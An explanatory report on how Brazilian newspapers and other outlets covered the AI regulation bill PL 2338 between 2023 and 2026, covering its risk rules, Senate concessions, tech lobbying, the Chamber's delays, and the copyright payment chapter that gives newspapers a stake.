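# How Brazilian newspapers covered the AI bill PL 2338, 2023–2025

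## What was PL 2338, and which outlets reported on it?

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. PL stands for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill." Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the other house of Congress, then took it up. If the Chamber changes the bill, the Senate votes on the changes before Brazil's president signs or vetoes it.

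The bill would impose duties on companies and public bodies that build or use AI. Newspapers have a financial interest in it, because the Senate's text would make AI companies pay for copyrighted works, and newspapers own many such works.

### Origins and calendar

The Chamber had already passed an AI bill before PL 2338. It approved PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, on 29 September 2021, with 413 votes in favour and 15 against. A briefing by the law firm TozziniFreire, *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), gives the vote count and describes the bill as a set of basic principles. These include non-discrimination, data protection, freedom of business models, and encouragement for companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, according to another firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento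 e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). Luísa Canziani, the deputy who wrote the version that passed, told colleagues that technology changes constantly and that the bill did not seek to limit it. The Rio Times reported that only the left-wing party PSOL opposed the bill; the party's leader, Talíria Petrone, wanted more public hearings first.

The vote did not always make headlines. Congresso em Foco, a news site that follows Congress, covered the debate within a story about a cooking gas subsidy, and at one point called the bill the legal framework for "international intelligence". One story is little evidence of how the press as a whole covered the bill, but PL 2338 drew far more attention three years later.

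In 2022 Pacheco set up a Senate commission of jurists to draft a replacement for three pending bills, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020 (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*, 2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the text for the others to discuss. The commission held public hearings and delivered its final report and a draft bill in December 2022. Pacheco based PL 2338 on that draft. In a later work plan, Senado Federal called it the most mature proposal on the subject so far.

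At a Senate hearing in 2023, a speaker for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition and consumer law, contrasted the principles of PL 21/2020 with the rights and obligations in PL 2338 (Senado Federal transcript). Much of the private sector preferred a law based on principles. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that companies argued in 2021 and 2022 for such a law, without risk rules. Both write for Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill, and they think that a law of principles alone would have had no effect.

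Pacheco introduced PL 2338 on 3 May 2023. The Senate passed a revised text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber gave it to a special committee, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and had not voted on it by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In August 2026, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as rapporteur.

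As a consequence of passing PL 2338, the Senate archived PL 21/2020 the same day, according to the same record. PL 21/2020 was a light bill that the Chamber had approved almost unanimously, and the Senate sent back the much heavier PL 2338 in its place.

### What the bill would do

The version relevant to most of the coverage is the one the Senate passed in December 2024. It classifies AI systems by the harm they could do and places stricter duties on the more dangerous uses. Before a system reaches the market, its developer can do a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that assigns the system a risk category, which the regulator can overrule. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' explanatory slides, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, this assessment is compulsory for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code.

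The bill bans uses at the top of the scale outright. No one could market a system that induces people to harm their own health or safety, or that predicts from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. Public authorities could not score citizens on their social behaviour to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets services. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, but the slides list national defence among the fields exempt from the law, so it is unclear how much that ban would cover.

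The ban on live facial recognition in public places has wide exceptions. Police could still use it in criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, to look for missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to carry out arrest warrants. Data Privacy Brasil opposed allowing these systems throughout 2024.

The bill permits high-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, under stricter duties. Examples include software that screens job applicants, systems that decide who qualifies for welfare benefits, and AI that helps doctors with a diagnosis, if it poses a significant risk to health. Whoever puts such a system on the market must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which analyzes how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and what would reduce the harm. The slides also list documentation, testing, measures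 against bias and a defined degree of human supervision as duties. The authorities could add new high-risk uses later.

The bill gives people affected by AI systems rights that increase with the system's risk. Anyone dealing with an AI system has a right to know that they are, and a right to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and ask for a human to review it. A rejected job applicant, for instance, could ask why the software ranked her low and request a human review. Zanatta and Rielli point out that a company may invoke trade secrets against a request for an explanation, and that the rights extend only as far as the state of the technology allows.

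The bill assigns enforcement to a network of regulators called the National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). Congresso em Foco reported on the day of the Senate vote that the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), which already enforces Brazil's data protection law, would coordinate the network. The Central Bank and the existing agencies for telecommunications, health products and civil aviation would remain responsible for AI in their own fields. Earlier plans included a single central authority, but the senators dropped that idea in 2024. Businesses in several industries had pressed for the sectoral model because they did not want one new agency to have so much power.

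### The outlets

Three dailies are central to the coverage: Folha de S.Paulo, O Globo and O Estado de S. Paulo, known as Estadão. Reuters Institute's *Brazil* (2025), a country profile in an annual survey of news audiences, calls them newspapers of record and places them just behind the big television brands in public trust. Folha, founded in 1921, belongs to Grupo Folha, which also controls the internet portal UOL and the polling institute Datafolha. Estadão, founded in 1875, belongs to Grupo Estado and has a centre-right, free-market leaning. O Globo, based in Rio de Janeiro, belongs to the Marinho family's Grupo Globo, whose television network is far better known than the paper.

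Their audiences are hard to compare. Published circulation was about 876,000 for Folha and 521,000 for Estadão in 2024, and about 373,000 for O Globo in 2021. But the following year's profile, Reuters Institute's *Brazil*, notes that Brazil's circulation auditor, the IVC, no longer audits Folha or Estadão. The ten best-selling papers that the IVC does audit sell slightly over a million copies a day combined. Trust in news of all kinds fell from 42% to 36% between the two surveys. Only 15% of Brazilians in the later survey paid for news online, while much of the dailies' reporting is behind a paywall.

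Each of the three groups also runs a news agency (Folhapress, Estadão Conteúdo and Agência O Globo) that sells articles to other papers and sites. A story about the bill in a regional paper may therefore have been written by a reporter in São Paulo or Brasília, and ten headlines can come from one piece of reporting. Other dailies, including Correio Braziliense, the capital's main paper, had their own staff covering the subject. In the south, Correio do Povo reported Motta's postponement under its own name in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026).

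Outside the dailies, Congresso em Foco covered the bill as congressional business, reporting what was on the agenda, who the rapporteur was and what the text contained. Brasil de Fato covered it from a left-wing perspective. Social movements, including the Landless Workers' Movement, launched Brasil de Fato as a weekly newspaper in 2003, and it now publishes mainly online. Núcleo is a non-profit newsroom that specialises in technology and social networks. Agência Pública, also a non-profit, does long investigations, often into powerful companies and politicians.

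An outlet's coverage of the bill could include news reports, editorials and guest articles, which are evidence of different things. A news report is a reporter's account of events and of what others said about them. An editorial is unsigned and gives the newspaper's position. A guest article is signed by an outsider, often a lawyer, an academic or a lobbyist, and gives that person's argument. Folha, for example, has long deliberately printed opposing views, so a guest article there attacking the bill is not evidence that Folha opposed it.

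The line between reporting and opinion is not always clear. Before the Senate committee's vote, Brasil de Fato wrote that the bill met resistance from industry and from Google and Meta. In another piece, it also took a side, blaming an earlier failed vote on lobbying and on "right and far-right forces".

### The first coverage, in 2023

In May 2023, when the bill was only days old, The Brazilian Report, an English-language publication about Brazil, led its technology newsletter with *For experts, AI regulation bill is born dated*. It reported that specialists had drafted the text before the boom in ChatGPT and similar language models, so the bill might be ineffective against the problems these create. It also explained the bill's risk levels, a supervisory agency linked to the president's office, and fines of up to 50 million reais (about 10 million dollars) or 2% of a company's revenue.

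The dates support the experts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the jurists handed in their draft the next month, after a year's work. But the timing may not have damaged the bill much, because a law that regulates uses does not depend much on the underlying technology. An employer who screens applicants with a chatbot makes the same kind of decision as one who uses an older program, and the applicants need the same protection. The criticism is stronger for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use and so are hard to classify under such a law. The senators seem to have seen this problem, since their December 2024 text defines both general-purpose and generative AI, requires an identifier in synthetic content, and obliges developers whose models pose a systemic risk to summarise their training data.

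IDP's *Draft bill introduced to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), another early account, announced the bill's introduction and credited the jurists with the text. The commission's rapporteur teaches at IDP, so the notice is better read as an announcement than as journalism. In August, Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the magazine of São Paulo's public research foundation, interviewed academics who wanted regulation to leave room for innovation and warned that no law could foresee every risk. One of them, Cristina Godoy, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, added that continued uncertainty about the rules could itself harm citizens.

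It is unclear how the three big dailies received the bill in May 2023 because much of what they published is behind paywalls. The Brazilian Report's newsletter is not a substitute for their coverage, since it was written in English, largely for readers outside Brazil. The lack of accessible coverage does not show that the dailies ignored the bill, and their later positions are not reliable evidence of how they received it that month.

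On 22 January 2024, Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that Pacheco had promised at a business forum in Zurich that the Senate would vote on the bill by April. The newspaper presented the bill as a set of limits on AI that would first be tested in that October's municipal elections. The Senate voted in December, two months after the elections.

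## How did the press report the lobbying and the votes in Congress?

The Senate missed Pacheco's April 2024 target by more than seven months. Much of the delay was in its temporary committee on AI (CTIA), which had to approve the bill before the full Senate could vote. The committee's rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, a member of former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party. Gomes needed a text that both his own side and the left-wing government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva would accept.

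### The delays of 2024

Gomes delivered his report on 7 June. According to the Senate's log of the bill, the committee cancelled its meeting of 12 June, members asked for more time on 18 June, and it held hearings from 1 to 3 July. On 4 July Gomes read out a revised, less strict text, but the committee again did not vote.

On 9 July the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote indefinitely. Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial para depois* (2024) covered this as a dispute about timing. Viana wanted to wait until after the municipal elections in October, because senators would be busy campaigning in their home states. Pacheco wanted a vote before the recess that began on 18 July. Viana said the decision was his own, and complained of "populist" critics who exploited people's fears to keep their likes. He may well have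 decided alone, but the opposition also wanted a delay. Its leader, Marcos Rogério, filed two requests for postponement that day, according to the Senate's log.

Five months later, Congresso em Foco instead attributed the mid-year delays to objections from industry and the big technology companies to Gomes's report. The two explanations are compatible, since a chair who wants consensus will wait while powerful groups object. But readers would have learned much less about those groups from the coverage in July than in December.

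Gomes read out a new text on 28 November. Brasil de Fato published the most detailed criticism of it, an article by Jonas Valente of the Oxford Internet Institute and Helena Martins of the Federal University of Ceará. They objected that the text let more kinds of project qualify for lighter duties, including any "of public interest". It also dropped most of the protections for workers, such as human review of automated decisions about employees and measures against mass dismissals. They had feared that the senators would stop regulators from adding new uses to the high-risk list, but acknowledged that this had not happened.

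In an opinion article in Brasil de Fato, Valente and Martins blamed technology companies, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the right for the committee's earlier failure to vote. They also accused the government of switching sides once its economic ministries joined the talks. The outlet added a note that the article does not necessarily reflect its editorial line. In the outlet's own news report, the criticism came from André Fernandes of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, who complained that many obligations had become mere "good practices".

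Congresso em Foco noted in *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* that the committee's vote, scheduled for 3 December, was a year behind schedule. The committee postponed it again after both government and opposition senators objected to points in the text. Viana gave them 48 hours to reach an agreement and warned that the committee would vote either way. They reached one, and on 5 December the committee approved the bill in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each member voted.

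### The two concessions

One concession removed social network algorithms from the high-risk list. Gomes's earlier text had included systems that automatically select, recommend and distribute content. That would have covered the feeds of YouTube, TikTok, X and Meta's networks, and made their owners subject to the bill's stricter duties.

Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) described the provision on algorithms as the main worry of the big technology companies, which had lobbied intensely, and reported that the committee had left it out. Núcleo's investigation, available in English from the Pulitzer Center as *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), reported that Gomes had rejected proposals from CNI and the ministry for industry and trade but accepted an amendment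 by Senator Marcos Rogério that removed the provision.

The Senate's log is consistent with this account. Gomes's lists of accepted amendments from 3 and 5 December are identical except that the second adds number 157, by Marcos Rogério. The log does not give the amendment's wording, so linking it to the concession is an inference. If it is correct, the concession came between 3 and 5 December.

How much the companies gained is less clear. A system that is not high-risk would still have to follow the bill's general rules. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigned on the bill, said the change went further, excluding these systems from the law's scope and leaving the matter to possible future legislation. It blamed pressure from technology companies and far-right parties.

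The other concession concerned information integrity, the bill's term for an information environment that is reliable, diverse and accurate. Opposition senators feared that it would lead to censorship. According to an Agência Brasil report that Brasil de Fato republished, Gomes deleted two passages at their request. The first included risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism among the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. The second, all of Article 31, required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market. He kept information integrity as one of the law's principles.

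Both sides said they were satisfied. Marcos Rogério said the text was now better for free expression. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said Gomes had cut a "somewhat confusing" provision and left the principle intact. Fernandes called the change a dilution but thought it might make little difference because the principle remained.

The opposition seems to have gained more from the deal. A principle can guide a regulator or a judge, but Article 31 imposed duties on developers. It also covered fundamental rights and the environment, so deleting it removed more than a disputed phrase about information. Newspapers mostly treated the deletion as part of the quarrel over censorship.

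The argument about censorship was hard to settle. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Núcleo that information integrity meant making systems more reliable, and did not require platforms to moderate individual posts. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who also supported the bill, conceded that specialists did not all understand the concept in the same way. Their disagreement does not make information integrity a form of censorship, but it helps to explain why senators could disagree about what they were voting on.

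### The Senate vote

The full Senate was also supposed to vote on 5 December. Senators approved urgent treatment of the bill but asked for more time to read the committee's text, and the vote moved to 10 December.

The vote was again symbolic. Congresso em Foco named three senators who declared their opposition: Hamilton Mourão and Cleitinho, both of Republicanos, and Eduardo Girão of Novo. The Senado Federal log lists these three and a fourth, Magno Malta of the Liberal Party. The vote was therefore not unanimous, although a lawyer wrote in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) that it was.

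The mistake is easy to make because a symbolic vote produces no count of the votes against. The committee's vote five days earlier had also rested on a deal between government and opposition, and by the end there was little resistance on the floor. Senators had filed 45 floor amendments, but the author of 14 withdrew his, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Liberal Party, Lula's Workers' Party and the Progressistas had each asked for a separate vote on one amendment, but all three requests were withdrawn.

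Outlets led their reports on the vote with different subjects. Brasil de Fato began with the protection of rights at work, in health and in security, then explained the risk levels and mentioned the artists who had come to watch. It did not mention the algorithms that the committee had taken off the high-risk list. Congresso em Foco led with the new regulatory system and quoted Gomes's boast that his text was neither left-wing nor right-wing but "of humanity". Folha's headline led with copyright, as the article's web address shows, but this is little evidence of what the rest of the article contains. Núcleo led with the lobbying in an investigation published the next day.

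Some of these differences depend more on the type of article than on the outlet. Within two weeks, Brasil de Fato published a guest article attacking the lobbyists, an even-handed account of the deal by a government agency, and its own report welcoming the bill's protections. Congresso em Foco stressed lobbying on 5 December but gave it little emphasis five days later. The framing of a single story is therefore a poor guide to an outlet's position on the bill. Because the big dailies have paywalls, the smaller outlets look more important in the freely available coverage than they may have been to readers at the time.

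### The Fake News Bill as precedent

Reporters who investigated the lobbying compared it with the campaign against the Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020), which would have made online platforms more accountable for content and advertising. The Senate passed that bill in 2020. The Chamber took it off its agenda on 2 May 2023, the day before Pacheco introduced PL 2338, and never put it back.

Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil’s “Fake News Bill”* (2025) reconstructed the lobbying campaign from visitor records, internal messages, document metadata and interviews. Google hired former president Michel Temer to argue its case in Brasília. Meta gave Sóstenes Cavalcante, an evangelical deputy, a paper listing Bible verses that platforms might remove if the bill passed, and the evangelical caucus then mobilised against the bill. Cavalcante told the reporters that his party had previously seen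 the companies as enemies, and that they now came to him whenever a bill threatened their interests.

The strongest evidence in the investigation is metadata showing that an employee of the Digital Citizenship Institute, a body funded by technology associations, wrote at least 12 suggested amendments on one day in April 2022. Various deputies then presented them as their own. The institute, now called the Digital Council, replied that lobbying is a legitimate part of democracy and that elected legislators decide what to do with the arguments they hear.

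PL 2338's copyright rule gave newspapers an interest in the bill, similar to the one they had in the Fake News Bill. Agência Pública reported that Grupo Globo lobbied for the Fake News Bill once it required platforms to pay for journalism, and that an O Globo editorial called its approval a "civilizational advance".

### What the investigations found about the AI bill

Núcleo's main finding about PL 2338 was that the companies, which had campaigned openly against the Fake News Bill, worked through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups on the AI bill. The Senate's lists of speakers give this some support. Speakers at the July 2024 hearings included representatives of the Digital Council, the software association ABES, CNI and an association for the digital economy, but Google also sent a manager under its own name.

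People who worked in the Senate or followed the committee also told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. The article does not name these sources or link any particular amendment to a company. Agência Pública documented the practice for the earlier bill, which makes the claim plausible, but for PL 2338 it remains an allegation.

The reporters asked the Senate for the names of visitors to the committee's meetings of 3 to 5 December, but the Senate's security department refused, citing Brazil's data protection law. The Pulitzer Center version notes that the Chamber answers similar requests. The Fake News Bill campaign may therefore be better documented partly because it took place in the Chamber, and the lack of comparable evidence about PL 2338 does not show that there was less lobbying.

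Agência Pública's *The block party* (November 2025) reported that Núcleo had counted 75 technology lobbyists at 15 companies. Meta employed at least 19 of them, and Google, including YouTube, employed 13. Two in three had previously worked in government bodies, and about half had joined their companies between 2021 and 2023, as the fight over the Fake News Bill intensified.

Núcleo found the 75 people on LinkedIn by snowball sampling, starting from known profiles and following the site's recommendations to similar ones. It counted only people who described their work as public policy, government relations or something close to it. The method misses anyone without an active profile or with a vague job title, so 75 is a minimum. It also leaves out employees of associations, which an earlier Núcleo report described as the main channel for lobbying on PL 2338. The count measures the size of the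 companies' permanent teams, not how many people worked on the AI bill.

### Industry's case

CNI wanted the law to regulate the final uses of AI, not its development, and to cover only risks listed in the text. The government wanted regulators to be able to add new high-risk systems as the technology changed. Inside the government, the ministry for industry and trade leaned towards CNI's position, arguing that investors needed legal certainty.

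With a closed list, a company knows its duties when it starts building a product, but people harmed by an unforeseen use have to wait for Congress to change the law. With an open list, the company cannot be sure its product will stay outside the stricter rules. CNI wanted a closed list, but the Senate kept the list open. Zanatta nonetheless told Núcleo that CNI had significant influence on the bill, and the weaker protections for workers were among the changes CNI had sought.

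ABES and other associations thought the copyright rule could make AI development in Brazil "unfeasible", and they also objected to the liability rules. The lawyer in Jornal Empresas e Negócios explained that developers and operators would be jointly liable for harm without proof of fault, so a small shop that only subscribes to an AI tool could have to answer for a defect in it. This objection is stronger than the general complaint that regulation stops innovation, because the shop cannot inspect or repair the tool.

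Her evidence on the high-risk list is weaker. She contrasts the European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk with a survey in which 33% of European start-ups expected their own products to be high-risk. The survey covers only start-ups' expectations, while the estimate covers all AI systems, so the gap does not show that the Commission's figure was wrong.

Industry groups took different positions on the bill, and speaking at a hearing did not necessarily mean opposing it. Febraban, the banks' federation, sent its director of innovation to the hearing of 3 July 2024, but the Senate's log lists speakers without their positions.

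### The Chamber, 2025 and 2026

The Chamber's special committee began its hearings in May 2025. Luísa Canziani, who had been the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur. The *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) promised panels with a balance of views. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings by the end of September.

Agência Pública reported that Bolsonaro visited Facebook's office in Brasília on 2 April 2025, where Meta's executives explained their objections to several bills, including ones on AI. Donald Trump had by then returned to the US presidency, and the large American technology companies had moved closer to him. But the report dates the companies' alliance with the Brazilian right to 2023, before Trump's return. It is hard to judge whether his return strengthened opposition to PL 2338, because the committee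 did not vote on the bill in 2025.

In July 2025 Folha published an article by Bioni, Mendes and Almeida on the bill. Laura Schertel Mendes had been rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the original text, so she was not writing as a detached expert.

In December the government sent Congress a companion bill to set up the SIA, the planned network of regulators. Ribeiro said he would merge it into his text, along with Redata, a scheme of tax breaks for data centres. He had also promised a vote before the recess, but Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported on 22 December that the committee had finished the year without voting. The article treated the delay mainly as a problem for the 2026 elections. One expert in the article blamed the delay on strong pressure from foreign technology companies, while another pointed out that deputies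 had introduced more than 230 bills on AI, which made a coherent law difficult.

By June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again, Ribeiro had ruled out the plan to include the tax breaks and was asking for priority for a separate data-centre bill, according to Sobreira (2026) in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Ribeiro was also that bill's rapporteur. The government had originally estimated that the data-centre bill would cost 7.2 billion reais in lost tax between 2026 and 2028.

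This double role drew criticism in November. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported that Ribeiro favoured looser AI obligations for the sector and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. A director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil said it was hard not to suspect that he was serving the industry's interests. The visits prove little by themselves, because a rapporteur has good reason to meet the companies he is about to regulate. His work on the tax breaks is a better reason to watch how he handles the Senate's text.

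By early December 2026 the Chamber had still not voted on PL 2338, though headlines that month could suggest it had. On 3 December, Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the Chamber had approved a bill to regulate big technology companies. That bill was PL 4675/2025, which PB Agora's *Hugo e relator acertam votação do PL das big techs* (2026) had identified a week earlier. It deals with competition in digital markets, has a different rapporteur and now goes to the Senate. In Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, Motta stressed that the bill expressly forbids any interference with content moderation or freedom of expression.

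## How did newspapers report a copyright rule that could pay them?

Newspapers have a financial interest in PL 2338 because of a payment rule in its copyright chapter, Articles 62 to 66. In December 2024, industry groups asked senators to delete the chapter. The Senate kept it, and the dispute moved to the Chamber of Deputies.

### What the chapter requires

Under the rule, a developer that uses copyrighted works to build an AI system would have to pay the copyright owners, unless an exemption applies or the owners agree to free use. Gandelman (2026) reproduced the rule's full wording in *Indicação 76/2026* for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), whose copyright committee she chairs.

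The exemption, in Article 63, would cover scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries. They could use software to process protected works in bulk and extract text and data for AI research and development, if they had lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose. They could use only as much as the project required, without competing with the normal sale of the works or harming the owners' economic interests. They could keep copies only as long as necessary, and could not display or distribute the works.

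An institution with ties to a for-profit supplier of AI systems does not qualify, so a technology company could not avoid payment by mining through a research institute it controls. The culture ministry's copyright office, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, called this a clause against "data laundering" in *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), its slides for a presentation at the Chamber.

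Congresso em Foco, on the day of the Senate vote, and later The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* wrongly listed journalism among the exempt activities. Article 63 does not mention journalism, either in Gandelman's copy or in the passage that book publishers quoted to the Câmara dos Deputados. The outlets may have relied on an earlier draft. Their readers could have concluded that newsrooms would be free to mine other people's books.

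In all other cases, Article 64 lets owners forbid the use of their works. If a developer does use a work, Article 65 entitles its owner to payment, which the owner can negotiate alone or through a collective body like those that collect royalties for musicians. Congresso em Foco reported that payment would be due for systems offered commercially, but Article 65 does not limit payment to those systems, so a non-profit group that is not among the exempt institutions might also have to pay.

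Developers would also have to publish a summary of the protected content they used, subject to trade secret protection. Copyright owners living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent rights.

### A newspaper archive and a chatbot

Suppose a company wants to train a commercial chatbot on the archive of a São Paulo newspaper. The exemption does not apply because the purpose is commercial. The newspaper can refuse or negotiate a fee, on its own or jointly with other publishers. If the newspaper agrees, the company pays and mentions the archive in its public summary.

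The fee must be reasonable and proportionate, and take into account the size of the company and how far the chatbot's output competes with the original articles. A large company whose chatbot summarises the day's news should therefore pay more than a start-up whose tool corrects grammar. But the chapter sets no rate, minimum or formula, and gives no one the power to fix the fee if the talks fail. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, welcomed the Senate vote in *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* (2024) but acknowledged that the regulator's role in such negotiations was unclear.

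If the company has already trained on the archive, the newspaper can still forbid further use and claim damages. The chapter does not require the company to retrain the chatbot without the archive.

It is also uncertain who at the newspaper would benefit. Article 65 pays rights holders, which excludes journalists who have transferred their rights to an employer. Sérgio Branco, a director of the research institute ITS Rio, raised this problem at a hearing in August 2026, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). He also pointed out that journalism's greatest cost is establishing facts, which copyright does not protect. A chatbot can restate what a reporter discovered without copying her sentences, so even a well-paid training licence might not make up for the readers a newspaper loses.

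### The artists' campaign

Musicians and actors, rather than newspaper owners, campaigned most visibly for the copyright chapter. A few days before the Senate vote, Congresso em Foco ran the full text of an open letter from the singer Marisa Monte to members of Congress.

Monte argued that AI companies pay for electricity, water, skilled staff and data centres, and asked why creative work should be the only input they get for free. She cited a CISAC forecast that AI-generated music would cost rights holders 64 billion reais by 2028. CISAC is not a neutral source, because its member societies would probably handle much of the money paid under the bill. Monte also mentioned a separate letter to senators with more than 1,000 signatories, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Anitta and the actress Fernanda Montenegro. She included journalism among the sectors at risk.

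On 10 December 2024, Congresso em Foco reported that a group of artists had met Pacheco before the session. They included the singers Paula Lima, Paula Fernandes, Otto and Marina Sena and the actor Paulo Betti. Paula Lavigne, a producer who leads the musicians' advocacy group Procure Saber, was with them. She told the site that the right they were defending was broad and covered newspaper articles as well as music. She credited that description to the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes.

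CISAC gave a fuller account of the lobbying, reporting that Lavigne's group and a delegation from the Brazilian composers' union UBC also met Gomes and the government's leader, Randolfe Rodrigues. At a press conference, Sena said that nobody there was fighting AI, but that companies earning billions from people's work should pay for it.

### The publishers' stake

Journalism organisations had joined the campaign months earlier. On 8 April 2024, they and groups from music, film and television, publishing and drama sent senators a joint letter, which Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association, published. They wanted developers to get permission before using any protected work, "including journalistic content", to pay for it, and to bear the burden of proof in disputes.

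The Senate gave them less than this, because the bill's copyright chapter lets an owner forbid use but has no article that expressly obliges a developer to ask first. In comparing the bill with Brazil's existing copyright law, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais listed prior authorisation as a right under the existing law and left the corresponding space for the bill blank.

Carla Egydio, director of institutional relations at Ajor, the association of digital news publishers, also wrote an article with Drummond for Congresso em Foco. They urged senators to pass the bill and argued that transparency and a right to refuse were not enough without payment. The site gave Egydio's job title at the foot of the article, so readers could see whom she represented, and added its usual note that the text expressed the signatories' views.

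It is harder to establish whether the ANJ, the national newspaper association, supported the Senate's weaker wording. Barcellos, Marques and Sandes (2025) report in *Leis de proteção ao jornalismo no Brasil e impactos das IAGs* that it was one of 26 media organisations behind the 2023 *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, which call for authorisation before AI systems train on protected works. That is evidence only of what the ANJ wanted in general.

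Folha sued OpenAI on 20 August 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The first major Generative AI and copyright case in Brazil*. Folha alleged that OpenAI had collected its articles without permission, bypassed its paywall, and built a product that could reproduce passages without linking to the source. It also claimed unfair competition, because readers who got the news from ChatGPT had less reason to visit or subscribe. The complaint alleged that OpenAI accessed the site daily, according to a Reuters report quoted in MediaPost's *Brazilian Newspaper Files Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. Folha asked for damages, an end to the practice, and the destruction of the models involved.

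OpenAI replied that its model stores no copies of the articles, that training uses only their ideas, and that news reports consist largely of facts. The court never ruled on these arguments. On 25 May 2026 the parties announced a partnership that ended the lawsuit, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. The parties did not disclose the price.

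Accounts of what Folha sold differ. The media critic Christofoletti (2026) described the deal in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?* as supplying journalism to train AI models. OpenAI's announcement (2026) mentions summaries in ChatGPT with links to the original articles, and access to OpenAI's tools for UOL and Folha, but not training. This matters for the bill because the payment in Article 65 is for developing AI systems. If the deal covers only summaries, Folha could still have a claim under the bill for training.

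Estadão has licensed content too, according to *Impactos na comunicação social do PL 2338/2023* (Conselho de Comunicação Social, 2026). Marcos Alves de Souza, who heads the culture ministry's copyright office, presented these slides at the August hearing. He warned that without the bill, only the large media companies might manage to protect their copyright. The copyright chapter may therefore be worth more to Ajor's smaller members, who have little chance of a private deal with OpenAI, than to the big dailies.

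### The industry's objection

Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024) reproduces a letter against the copyright rules that more than 20 associations sent to the Senate's AI committee on 3 December 2024. Brasscom represents technology companies, but the software association ABES, the American Chamber of Commerce, the data-centre association and many farming groups also signed. The farming groups feared that the rules would make the AI tools they use scarcer and worse.

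To support the warning that AI development could become unfeasible, the signatories predicted that developers would train fewer models in Brazil and in Brazilian Portuguese, and that the country would lose investment in data centres and in the renewable energy to run them. They pointed to Japan and Singapore, which broadly allow training, and to the European Union, where owners of publicly available works can opt out. They asked senators to delete the copyright rules and discuss them separately or, failing that, to declare training legal unless an owner objects.

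The Senate's text also lets owners object. The main difference is that when an owner does not object, the developer pays to use the work under the bill but uses it for free under the associations' proposal. The letter contains no estimate of these payments, so it is hard to judge whether they would make AI development unfeasible or only more expensive. The letter also includes an objection to disclosing training datasets, although the chapter the Senate passed requires only a summary.

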